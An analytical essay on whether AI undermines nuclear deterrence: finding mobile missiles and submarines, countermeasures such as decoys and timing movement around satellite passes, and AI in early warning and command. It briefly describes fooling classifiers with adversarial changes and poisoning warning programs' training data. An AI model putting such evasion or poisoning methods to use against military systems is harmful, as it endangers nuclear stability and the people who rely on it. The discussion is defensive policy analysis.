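Preble and Ruiz conclude from such cases that a secure retaliatory force is enough for the United States. They see the American modernisation programme as an attempt to gain the ability to dominate any escalation. They consider it dangerous and expensive, putting its cost at $1.7 trillion and growing. They would prefer agreements to limit counterforce weapons and missile defences, starting with Russia if China refuses to join.

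Their reading of Kennedy is persuasive, but their method limits what they can conclude from it. They criticise Kroenig for drawing general laws from unrepeatable events, yet they write that the historical record "consistently" shows nuclear weapons to be useful only for defence. By that standard, Cuba cannot prove either that superiority works or that it never does. They take a better objection to Kroenig from one of Sechser's reviews, and it does not depend on history. If the side with the larger arsenal is always more resolved, and both sides know which one that is, the weaker side should concede at once and no crisis should occur.

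The best answer to this view is that governments have not behaved as if the stalemate were permanent. Lieber and Press make this case in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. An attack that was once hopeless may therefore look feasible to later planners. They also expect the competition to continue whatever nuclear strategists advise, because the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are the ones armies want for conventional wars.

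Spending alone is ambiguous evidence, however, because governments buy different things with it. Airborne command posts and relay aircraft protect the ability to retaliate, which a believer in the nuclear revolution would recommend, since a stalemate lasts only if both sides maintain it. Only spending on finding and destroying the opponent's forces suggests that a government hopes to escape the stalemate. Even that spending may have a political explanation. Preble and Ruiz cite the political scientist Alexandre Debs, who argues that nobody can easily tell which nuclear policies work, so leaders pursue superiority because voters and allies take it as a sign of competence. This probably explains part of the spending, but it does not fit well with Milne's archival finding that American and Soviet officials kept looking for a way out of the stalemate.

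Lieber and Press think the most powerful states can still build forces that would survive an attack, but that weaker states with small arsenals will struggle to. If they are right, Waltz and Jervis's argument could still hold between the United States and Russia but fail for a country like North Korea, because a stronger opponent might hope to find and destroy its few launchers.

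## Whether AI can find hidden submarines and mobile missiles

In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press doubt the nuclear stalemate for two technical reasons. They argue that more accurate missiles have made it less useful to put weapons behind thick concrete, and that better sensors have made it less useful to hide them. In the formula introduced earlier, accuracy raises *k*, the chance of destroying a launcher that the attacker has located, and sensing raises *f*, the chance of locating it. AI matters most for *f*, because much of the work of finding a launcher is picking it out of a huge amount of data.

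### Accuracy and sensing

There is strong evidence that missiles have become more accurate. In the mid-1980s, half the warheads from the most advanced American ballistic missile would have landed within 183 metres of the target. By 2010 the typical distance was between 90 and 120 metres, and newer fuzes have since had roughly the same effect as a further 40 per cent improvement in accuracy. Press calculates in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that two Minuteman warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today, even without the new fuzes.

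Accuracy also lets an attacker aim more warheads at each silo. Planners used to stop at two, because the explosion of a warhead that missed could destroy or deflect the ones behind it. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that this problem disappears if warheads no longer miss, even if some still malfunction. Lieber and Press estimate that a modern submarine warhead succeeds 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, if warheads fail independently, two per silo would leave about two of 200 silos intact on average. Three per silo would give an 82 per cent chance of destroying all 200, but would take 600 warheads.

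Lieber and Press have less direct evidence on sensing. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The Belfer Center brief on their article lists tools the United States could now use for this task, including better radar satellites, drones, sensors left on the ground and much faster data processing. Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could watch. Ludvik points out that they warn in a footnote against applying the result directly to much bigger countries like Russia and China.

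Because of secrecy, researchers studying submarines had to rely on evidence from the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ludvik thinks this evidence shows that submarines were once vulnerable but leaves their current vulnerability uncertain.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas made a sharper objection in a published exchange, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019). Lieber and Press had assumed that advances in listening and data processing, which helped the US Navy against Soviet submarines, would help again. Snyder and Pelopidas replied that physics limits how much these advances can help. They argued that a serious estimate has to start from the greatest distance at which a hunter can hear an American submarine, and that Lieber and Press had not tried to work it out. This is a good objection for American submarines,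 but it is less reassuring for Russian and Chinese ones, which are easier to hear.

### How far a launcher can drive between two pictures

If a satellite photographs a mobile launcher and the next picture comes ten minutes later, a launcher travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could by then be up to 8.3 kilometres away in any direction. The attacker would have to search a circle of about 218 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it would be 36 times as large.

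| Time since the last sighting | Greatest distance driven | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | about 218 km² |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | about 1,960 km² |
| 60 minutes | 50 km | about 7,850 km² |
| 4 hours | 200 km | about 126,000 km² |

These are upper limits, since heavy trucks mostly keep to roads. The gap depends on how many satellites the attacker has and what they carry. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) examines whether cheap small satellites could shorten it. The American company Planet has 21 camera satellites that pass over a given place six times a day on average, or about every four hours. It plans up to 30 passes a day, which would still leave 48 minutes between them.

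Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, but they used to be expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area at most 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million each.

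One small radar satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the 2007 design. A hundred of them would therefore cover a similar area for about the cost of one more large satellite, but they would pass overhead far more often. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface.

AI can shorten the time it takes to interpret satellite pictures, though not the wait for the next satellite to pass overhead. If satellites take a picture every ten minutes and analysts need 50 minutes to interpret it, the attacker's information may be an hour old. Software that interpreted the picture almost at once would cut the search area from 7,850 square kilometres to about 218. It could also use roads, terrain and the launcher's past movements to rule out parts of that area.

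The attacker's missiles then take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. If the crew is warned and drives off as the missiles are fired, after a 30-minute flight the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 1,960 square kilometres, even if the attacker knew its exact starting position. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that covering every place it could have reached would take up to a dozen warheads if it had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could choose between several roads or drive off them.

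Sending the missile a new target position in flight would reduce that number. But the United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch, because an opponent might interfere with the signal. Press recalls an American expert who wished rivals would allow such updates, because "we'd be in there in a minute". Existing ballistic missile warheads also cannot change course after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes into the flight.

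### Picking a launcher out of the traffic

AI can help more with telling launchers apart from other vehicles. Suppose a region contains 20 launchers and 20,000 trucks of similar size, and a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It would flag 19 launchers and 200 trucks, so only about 9 per cent of the vehicles it flags would be launchers.

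The next table shows what happens as the classifier improves, if the attacker uses 12 warheads on everything it flags. The figures are illustrative.

| Share of trucks mistaken for launchers | False targets | All targets, including 19 launchers | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 219 | 2,628 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 39 | 468 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 21 | 252 |

With a 1 per cent error rate, the attack would take more warheads than the United States has deployed. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce the number needed by 2,160, more than the entire deployed American force, so better information would substitute directly for a larger arsenal in this case.

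But the classifier misses one launcher in 20 on average, however few trucks it flags. If its misses are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of finding all 20 launchers. Engineers can make it more sensitive, but then it will usually flag more trucks. A second look helps only if it does not repeat the errors of the first. Two independent looks, each with a 1 per cent error rate, would leave about two false targets, but a fuel tanker that resembles a launcher in one radar image will probably resemble one in the next.

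Fetter and Sankaran give a more pessimistic example, in which an error rate of 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million similar vehicles for each launcher. This ratio is reasonable for a search of all the traffic in a large country, but too high for an attacker who has already narrowed the search to the region around a known base.

They also describe a US Air Force test of a target-recognition program. The program worked well on data like its training data, which showed a single missile from an oblique angle. On data showing several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but indicated a success rate of 90 per cent. For an attacker, that overestimate could be more dangerous than the errors.

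The side hiding its forces can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. A change designed to fool one program often fools others, so the hiding side does not need a copy of the searching side's software. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed methods of protecting classifiers against such changes.

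Most of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. The experiments that Fetter and Sankaran cite date mainly from 2014 to 2021. Progress has continued since then, despite a forecast from the same period that the cost of computing would make it unsustainable. Press expects better algorithms and more training data to make hiding steadily harder. Today's systems would probably do much better than the Air Force program did.

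Better software does not remove the shortage of realistic data, however. An attacker can train its system only on what the defender does in peacetime, and the defender can keep its best disguises for a war. In 1991 Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile defence system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to its software before the system worked against the missiles. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would not have time to learn this way.

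### Sound, wakes, light and magnetism

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mainly look for submarines by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from machinery and propellers. It gives a submarine's direction and, after some manoeuvring, its position, without revealing the listener.

Submarine builders have responded by isolating machinery from the hull and making propellers quieter, while growing ship traffic has made the oceans louder. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the range at which passive sonar can detect submarines appears to be shrinking for all submarines, even though sonar has improved. Nuclear submarines are now so hard to hear that they occasionally collide.

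AI can help separate a submarine's faint sound from background noise, but Stefanick argues that better processing cannot fully make up for a quieter target. The sea distorts sound in changing ways, and a system that reacts to weaker signals also produces more false alarms.

Active sonar avoids part of this problem by sending out a powerful pulse and listening for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise, though coatings on the hull can absorb some of the pulse. In a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Clark and Walton expect new long-range active sonars to force American submarines to rely more on jamming and deception, and to use noise as well as avoid it.

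Some researchers hope to find submarines by their wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect when it concentrates on a small patch of sea. The radar's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a large area, so the operators must already know roughly where the submarine is. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves, so a crew can defeat this method by staying deep and slow.

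Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and measures how long they take to return and how strong they are, according to a CSIS primer. Water absorbs and scatters light, so lidar's range underwater is short. Quantum versions may not extend it much. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that one such device could detect an underwater target only 70 metres further away than an ordinary laser of the same very low power.

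Magnetic sensors detect the disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. This signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Ordinary sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres, and the best quantum sensors might detect one from a few kilometres. Natural changes in the Earth's field are also far larger than the signal.

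Underwater drones could carry these sensors closer to a submarine. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that such mobile sensors are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. But most drones are slow, cannot stay out for long, and have difficulty sending data while submerged. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes live data transmission from deep water as a distant aspiration. A drone could surface or visit an underwater relay station to send its report, but the report would then arrive late.

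The size of the ocean is an even bigger obstacle. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of targets in Russia. A drone that travelled at 12 kilometres an hour and could detect a submarine up to five kilometres away on either side would search 2,880 square kilometres a day. Fetter and Sankaran therefore estimate that searching the whole area once a day would take about 100,000 drones.

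A state whose submarines stay in a small area has more reason to worry. By the same calculation, about 350 drones could search one million square kilometres in a day if nobody interfered with them.

### One detection is not a track

To threaten a submarine throughout a crisis, an attacker has to follow it or find it again very often, because it can move before the missiles arrive. At five knots a submarine can travel about 220 kilometres in a day, so a day-old sighting leaves about 155,000 square kilometres to search.

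Following a missile submarine is difficult even for a skilled crew. If a trailing vessel has a 95 per cent chance of keeping contact each day, it has only a 21 per cent chance of keeping it for 30 days in a row. It may find the submarine again after losing it, but a disarming strike requires contact with every submarine at the same time. Fetter and Sankaran think that an underwater drone would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

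Crewed attack submarines can keep up, but the United States had 50 of them in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, by Stefanick's count. In a war, the navy would also need them to attack ships, hit targets on land and protect supplies.

Cold War successes in finding submarines depended on favourable conditions. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Better sensors could still help in such places. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that quantum magnetic sensors might detect very quiet submarines passing through a narrow channel such as the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan.

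Russia and China can avoid these channels by keeping their submarines in seas close to home, which strategists call bastions. Stefanick lists the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk for Russia, and the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea for China. Aircraft, warships, mines and fixed sensors can protect submarines there from American forces hunting them. Guarding these seas ties down forces that both navies could use elsewhere, but staying close to home gives them an advantage in adopting new technology, because a navy can install and maintain underwater sensors much more easily near its own coast than near its opponent's. Stefanick therefore expects new sensors and drones to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, and thinks that these submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

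In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) compares quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) makes the opposite forecast, warning that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". The more recent studies are more convincing on existing kinds of sensor, because the limits they describe come mostly from physics and the size of the ocean, which better software cannot change. Forecasts several decades ahead are much less certain, since AI might help to invent new kinds of sensor. The relevant data on current submarines are also secret.

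### How the hiding side can reply

MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that scholars have greatly underestimated how hard it is to track mobile missiles because they implicitly assume that the crews operate them badly. A competent crew knows when satellites pass overhead and can wait to move until no sensor is watching, a tactic described in a research proposal published as the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021).

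Suppose satellites pass every ten minutes, and the launcher is under a bridge, in a tunnel or beneath netting at each pass. The attacker never gets a new position, so the search area keeps growing. After a total of one hour's driving between passes at 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 7,850 square kilometres, the same area as if there were no satellites. More frequent pictures help the attacker only if the launcher is visible in them. A faster launcher is also harder to find, since driving at 70 kilometres an hour instead of 50 nearly doubles the area it could be in.

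The defender can also make launchers harder to recognise by building decoys that look and move like them, or by making the real launchers look like ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would be carried in what looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded commercial one. Fetter and Sankaran write that even the best satellite pictures could not have distinguished this lorry from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads.

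Other countermeasures target the sensors more directly. A defender can jam radar satellites, or destroy some in a crisis to open gaps in coverage, though attacking satellites could widen the conflict. At sea, the defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

AI can help with this deception. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce false radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Better sonar processing can also help a missile submarine detect another submarine following it.

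Deception is harder against an attacker that combines several kinds of sensor. A plywood launcher may fool a camera but not a sensor that measures heat or ground vibration, so a good decoy has to imitate the real vehicle's heat and vibration as well as its appearance. Press acknowledges the dispute over whether AI will be as useful for fooling sensors as for interpreting their data. He adds that even sceptics expect operators of nuclear forces to become less confident that their forces would survive. A government cannot see what its opponent's sensors detect, so it may fear a breakthrough that has not happened.

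A large arsenal can also make up for poor tracking. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin (2007) doubted that a planned American radar satellite system could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers, but he still concluded that their survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. According to Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Chinese surveillance now also calls into question the survival of mobile launchers in new US Army and Marine Corps units. Those units are conventional, but they have the same problem of staying hidden.

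### Would a president trust the answer?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI, as they explain in a *Foreign Affairs* essay and on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that AI is well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can process, and China shows its launchers at public parades, which provides training images. Winter-Levy thinks AI might reduce the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude.

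An attacker would have only minutes or hours to find and destroy nearly all of the defender's force. Many countermeasures are simple, so a state does not need AI as good as its opponent's to keep its forces hidden. A faster truck or netting over a road may be enough to defeat a very sophisticated search.

Lalwani asks what would happen if someone told the president that an AI system could locate all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt the claim, because nobody can fully test such a system in advance, just as nobody can fully test an attack on a rival's command. In peacetime, analysts could examine the vehicles the system flagged and count the false alarms. But they could not count the launchers that no sensor had ever detected, and those are the errors that matter most to an attacker.

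Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow for exceptions. A state might gain a temporary lead, as the United States did over Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though Winter-Levy does not think that lead was ever large enough for a disarming strike. AI might also invent an unforeseen method of detection, or improve so fast that a rival has no time to respond.

A sudden advance in underwater detection would be more dangerous than an equally sudden advance in reading satellite pictures, because a state can spread its launchers out and cover them with netting in days but needs years to design and build a quieter submarine. However, the physical limits on underwater detection make such an advance less likely.

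Fetter and Sankaran, too, think a technologically advanced opponent can offset the threat from machine learning, and they doubt that any major power can gain a lasting ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war. They add that small satellites could make early warning and communications harder to destroy. They are less sure how governments will react to constant surveillance. Camouflage and decoys should defeat this surveillance, but a government that does not trust them may build more nuclear weapons as well.

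## Whether AI makes warning and command more reliable

A command advantage also depends on recognising an attack on one's own country and getting orders to the forces that survive it. Software has done part of this work since the 1950s, when the American SAGE air defence network used large computers to track aircraft from radar data. By the 1970s, warning satellites could automatically detect the heat of a rocket motor. Hays (2026) traces this history in *On the Precipice*, a report for FAS, but considers today's AI "of an entirely different order of speed and scope".

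Most of the older programs follow fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, and the same data always give the same result. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that planners have preferred such programs for nuclear systems because their behaviour is predictable and verifiable. Machine-learning programs derive their own rules from examples. They can recognise patterns that no engineer described, but their response to a case unlike any of the examples is much harder to predict.

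### What the United States, China and Russia have disclosed

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. He also described opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems, which suggests that much of this adoption had not yet happened. According to Mishra and Reiner, the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly. Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points.

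The known American uses of AI here are modest. Missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to spot launches and calculate trajectories, and human operators check the result. A program called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody could see it all together. Machine learning also helps predict when equipment will fail.

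Claims that go further rest on inference. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that the United States is already integrating cutting-edge AI, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the National Nuclear Security Administration's national laboratories. This is weak evidence about NC3, because those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network or the launch communications. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" as the Pentagon adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, apart from cyber security for NC3, where work continues. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that even outside the nuclear field, some early results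 have fallen short of the hype.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires new data to reach the user within five seconds, and preferably two. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) describes the aim as cutting through the confusion of missile defence. Nuclear warning relies on the same kinds of data, so the software could easily be used there too, though this is again an inference.

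China's official papers state principles but give few details. A November 2025 white paper on arms control lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is developing. For specifics, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) therefore relies on technical articles, news reports and contracts. A state aerospace company began work in 2015 on deep learning to combine data from several radars. In 2020 a branch of the military reportedly ordered an AI platform to detect cyber threats, and researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles. All of this would be useful in nuclear command, but none of it proves that China uses AI there. China may be able to adopt AI faster than its rivals because its command system, as Saltini and colleagues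 describe it, is much simpler and free of Cold War hardware.

Public evidence about Russia is even thinner, and it does not establish whether machine learning has any part in Russian warning or launch decisions. Saltini and colleagues write that Russia, like the United States, has a vast, decades-old network that it must modernise without ever switching it off. Russia also has a strong motive to improve its warning systems, because its satellites and radars decayed badly after the Soviet collapse, but this does not show that it uses machine learning in them.

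### Which uses protect retaliation and which help to disarm

Early warning mainly protects the ability to retaliate, since a state that recognises an attack in time can launch threatened missiles, get bombers off the ground and move its leaders. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of past launches, or recognise readings that suggest a broken sensor. Good warning also helps an attacker, because it shows missile defences where the opponent's retaliation is coming from.

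Intelligence fusion is about equally useful for warning of an attack and for finding targets. Software that combines radar, satellite and signals data to recognise an incoming salvo can use much of the same data to find mobile launchers. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, whose 2018 report Saalman summarises, argued that AI surveillance could cause instability just by making a country's retaliation less credible, even if the country could still retaliate.

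Faster planning and retargeting would probably help an attacker more than its victim. After a first strike, the victim has to find out which of its weapons survived and give them new targets, and Hays suggests that AI could speed this up. But a government with submarines at sea can take hours to do this, and targets such as cities and air bases do not move. An attacker trying to disarm its opponent has much less time. In the earlier example of 300 silos, it had to identify the missiles that survived its first salvo and fire again before their crews launched them. Software that assessed the damage and reassigned warheads within a minute or two would make that second salvo more likely to succeed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on an American tool for fast targeting and on continuing worries about how much power software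 agents should have.

Better message routing mostly helps a state retaliate, because a retaliating state, unlike a first striker, cannot choose a moment when all its links are working. Suppose a command post has three independent routes to a submarine, each with an even chance of working, but its staff have time to try only two. An order would get through 75 per cent of the time. Software that tried all three would raise this to 87.5 per cent if it never failed. If it failed more than one time in seven and blocked all three routes when it did, the staff would do better without it. Hays warns that software that reroutes messages around damage could also accidentally leave out a key decision-maker, so that authority passes to someone else without anyone having decided it.

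The least controversial use of AI is maintenance, where it keeps radars, radios and missiles working more of the time. This helps in any war but matters most to a state that cannot choose when the war starts. Hays rates this use low risk. AI for cyber defence is also mainly protective, but the same capabilities can help an attacker.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a day without one. Over ten million days, there would be about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect about 999 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Despite the system's accuracy, an alarm would mean a real attack only about half the time.

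If AI cut false alarms tenfold, there would be about 100 for every 999 real alarms, so an alarm would mean an attack about 91 per cent of the time. Better detection alone would make almost no difference, because even a system that caught every attack would still be right only about half the time if it raised as many false alarms as before.

The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

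| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, with false alarms at 1 in 10,000 | Alarm is real, with false alarms at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 99.9% |

In quiet times, most alarms from even the improved system would be false. In a severe crisis, leaders would have good reason to believe an alarm from either system, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. False alarms may also be more likely in a crisis, because forces are moving, exercises look like preparations for an attack, and opponents may be jamming sensors.

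The political situation therefore matters as much as the sensors, and Agahi doubts that AI can judge it well. Recognising a launch is a different task from deciding whether it is an attack. A program could try to estimate the danger from news and intelligence reports, but that estimate would affect how it interpreted ambiguous signals, just as people's sense of a crisis affects how they interpret them.

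### Why nobody can measure these numbers

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past attacks. Detection is easier to study because countries often test missiles and launch satellites. But detecting a few test launches under normal conditions is poor evidence that a system could detect hundreds of simultaneous launches while the enemy attacks its sensors.

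False alarms happen too rarely for good statistics. If a system runs for *n* days without a false alarm, engineers can use a standard rule of thumb to say with 95 per cent confidence that the daily rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, they would have to run the system for 300,000 days, or about 820 years, without a false alarm. Every major software update would restart the count. Engineers can simulate millions of days, but simulations contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

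A government told that its new system is right 91 per cent of the time should therefore ask where the number came from. An accurate test result could still be a very poor guide to how the system would perform in a real nuclear crisis.

### What a second sensor adds

Adding an independent sensor improves the reliability of warnings much more than upgrading an existing one. Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000 and detect 99.9 per cent of attacks, and officers treat a warning as serious only when both agree. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days on average, and both will still detect about 99.8 per cent of attacks. The gain shrinks quickly if some errors have a common cause.

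| Warning system | Rate of false alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Two sensors, one in ten of the first's false alarms shared | about 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Two sensors, one in 100 shared | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.99% |

The main technical objection to fusing all warning data with one AI program is that a flaw in the program can make both the satellite data and the radar data appear to show an attack. Operators would see two confirmations that came from the same error. They can avoid this by keeping a separate route from each sensor to a human analyst, and by having the AI compare the two results but not produce both.

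Past false alarms support this advice. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning system, and its displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected nothing. Hays notes that the alarm led to a first conference to assess the threat, but not to the missile attack conference that would have come next. A program that took its data from the same displays would have confirmed the attack.

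In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. It reported five launches with high confidence, but ground radars did not confirm them. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and that knowledge of strategy was not in the sensor data. The episode also supports using better software, because a machine-learning program trained on many examples of sunlit clouds might have prevented the alarm.

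However, if both sensors must agree, an attacker could prevent any alarm by blinding one of them. A state that depends on launch on warning might then lose its silos while it waited for confirmation. A state whose forces can survive an attack can accept the requirement.

### When operators trust the machine too much

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its answer even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. This can cancel out a technical improvement. In a hypothetical example, a warning program raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days on average, and officers catch 90 per cent of these errors, leaving one uncaught false alarm per 100,000 days. A new program makes only a fifth as many errors, but if officers come to trust it and catch only 40 per cent of them, the rate of uncaught false alarms rises to 1.2 per 100,000 days.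 This can happen even with careful officers, because someone who has seen the machine be right for ten years has a sensible reason to trust it.

Hays cites the *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, as a warning about automated speed. The case does not fit automation bias very well, because the ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the machine might have helped. A better example of automation bias is from the 2003 Iraq war, when the software of an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The operators accepted the classification and shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members.

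Agahi's example comes from the 2026 war against Iran, in which the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. This greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats it as a case of acting on assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. Militaries made such mistakes long before AI, so the strike is better evidence that intelligence needs checking than that the software had a particular fault. But checking uses up some of the time that commanders had adopted the software to save.

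A human in the loop is therefore useful only to the extent that they have the time, information and confidence to disagree. Hays recommends interfaces that show leaders several interpretations and their consequences instead of a single answer to approve or reject.

### Unfamiliar attacks, false data and unexplained answers

A warning program has to recognise an event for which no real examples exist. Developers can train it on missile tests, satellite launches and simulations, but a real attack might use new weapons, unusual routes or heavy jamming. In the US Air Force test described earlier, the target-recognition program was usually wrong on unfamiliar images but still indicated high confidence. DIU's requirement that every output include a confidence score is sensible, but such a score would have made that program more misleading. A useful system would have to detect unfamiliar data and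 lower its confidence.

An opponent could deliberately make matters worse by corrupting the examples a program learns from, which engineers call data poisoning, or by feeding false readings to the finished system. Hays points out that allies may also share data an opponent has already manipulated. A nuclear power planning an attack would want to hide it, but would have little reason to fake one, since the victim might launch in response. A third country or a terrorist group might be less cautious about faking an attack.

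Opacity makes these errors harder to catch. If a program reports a 91 per cent chance of attack without showing why, an officer cannot tell whether it has detected rocket plumes or reacted to a faulty sensor. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyber governance whom Saalman cites, expects this opacity to make people doubt such systems in an emergency. Too much doubt is also dangerous, because an officer may dismiss a correct warning. DIU asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would both help if someone has time to read them.

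Errors can also spread from one function to the next. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle in which each stage uses the results of the one before. If a program misidentifies a satellite launch as a missile launch, the planning software may propose responses to an attack, and the targeting software may move the supposed launch site up the target list. By the time the president sees the options, several screens may show matching information because it all came from the same mistake.

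### What the cyber capabilities of 2026 change

AI systems became much better at finding and using software flaws in 2026. Much of the debate has been about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially kept from general release because of this ability, and stronger models have followed. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives most weight to the discovery of unknown flaws, which used to be slow and expensive work for experts. An analysis on the law and policy site Just Security considers discovery less important than the ability to exploit a flaw without human help, possibly within minutes or hours of finding it.

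The second ability may matter more for defenders. Attackers have historically used only 5 to 6 per cent of discovered flaws, partly because turning a flaw into a working attack took so much skilled labour. Defenders could therefore repair the most dangerous flaws first and leave the rest for later. Leaving them would no longer be safe if AI made most flaws usable.

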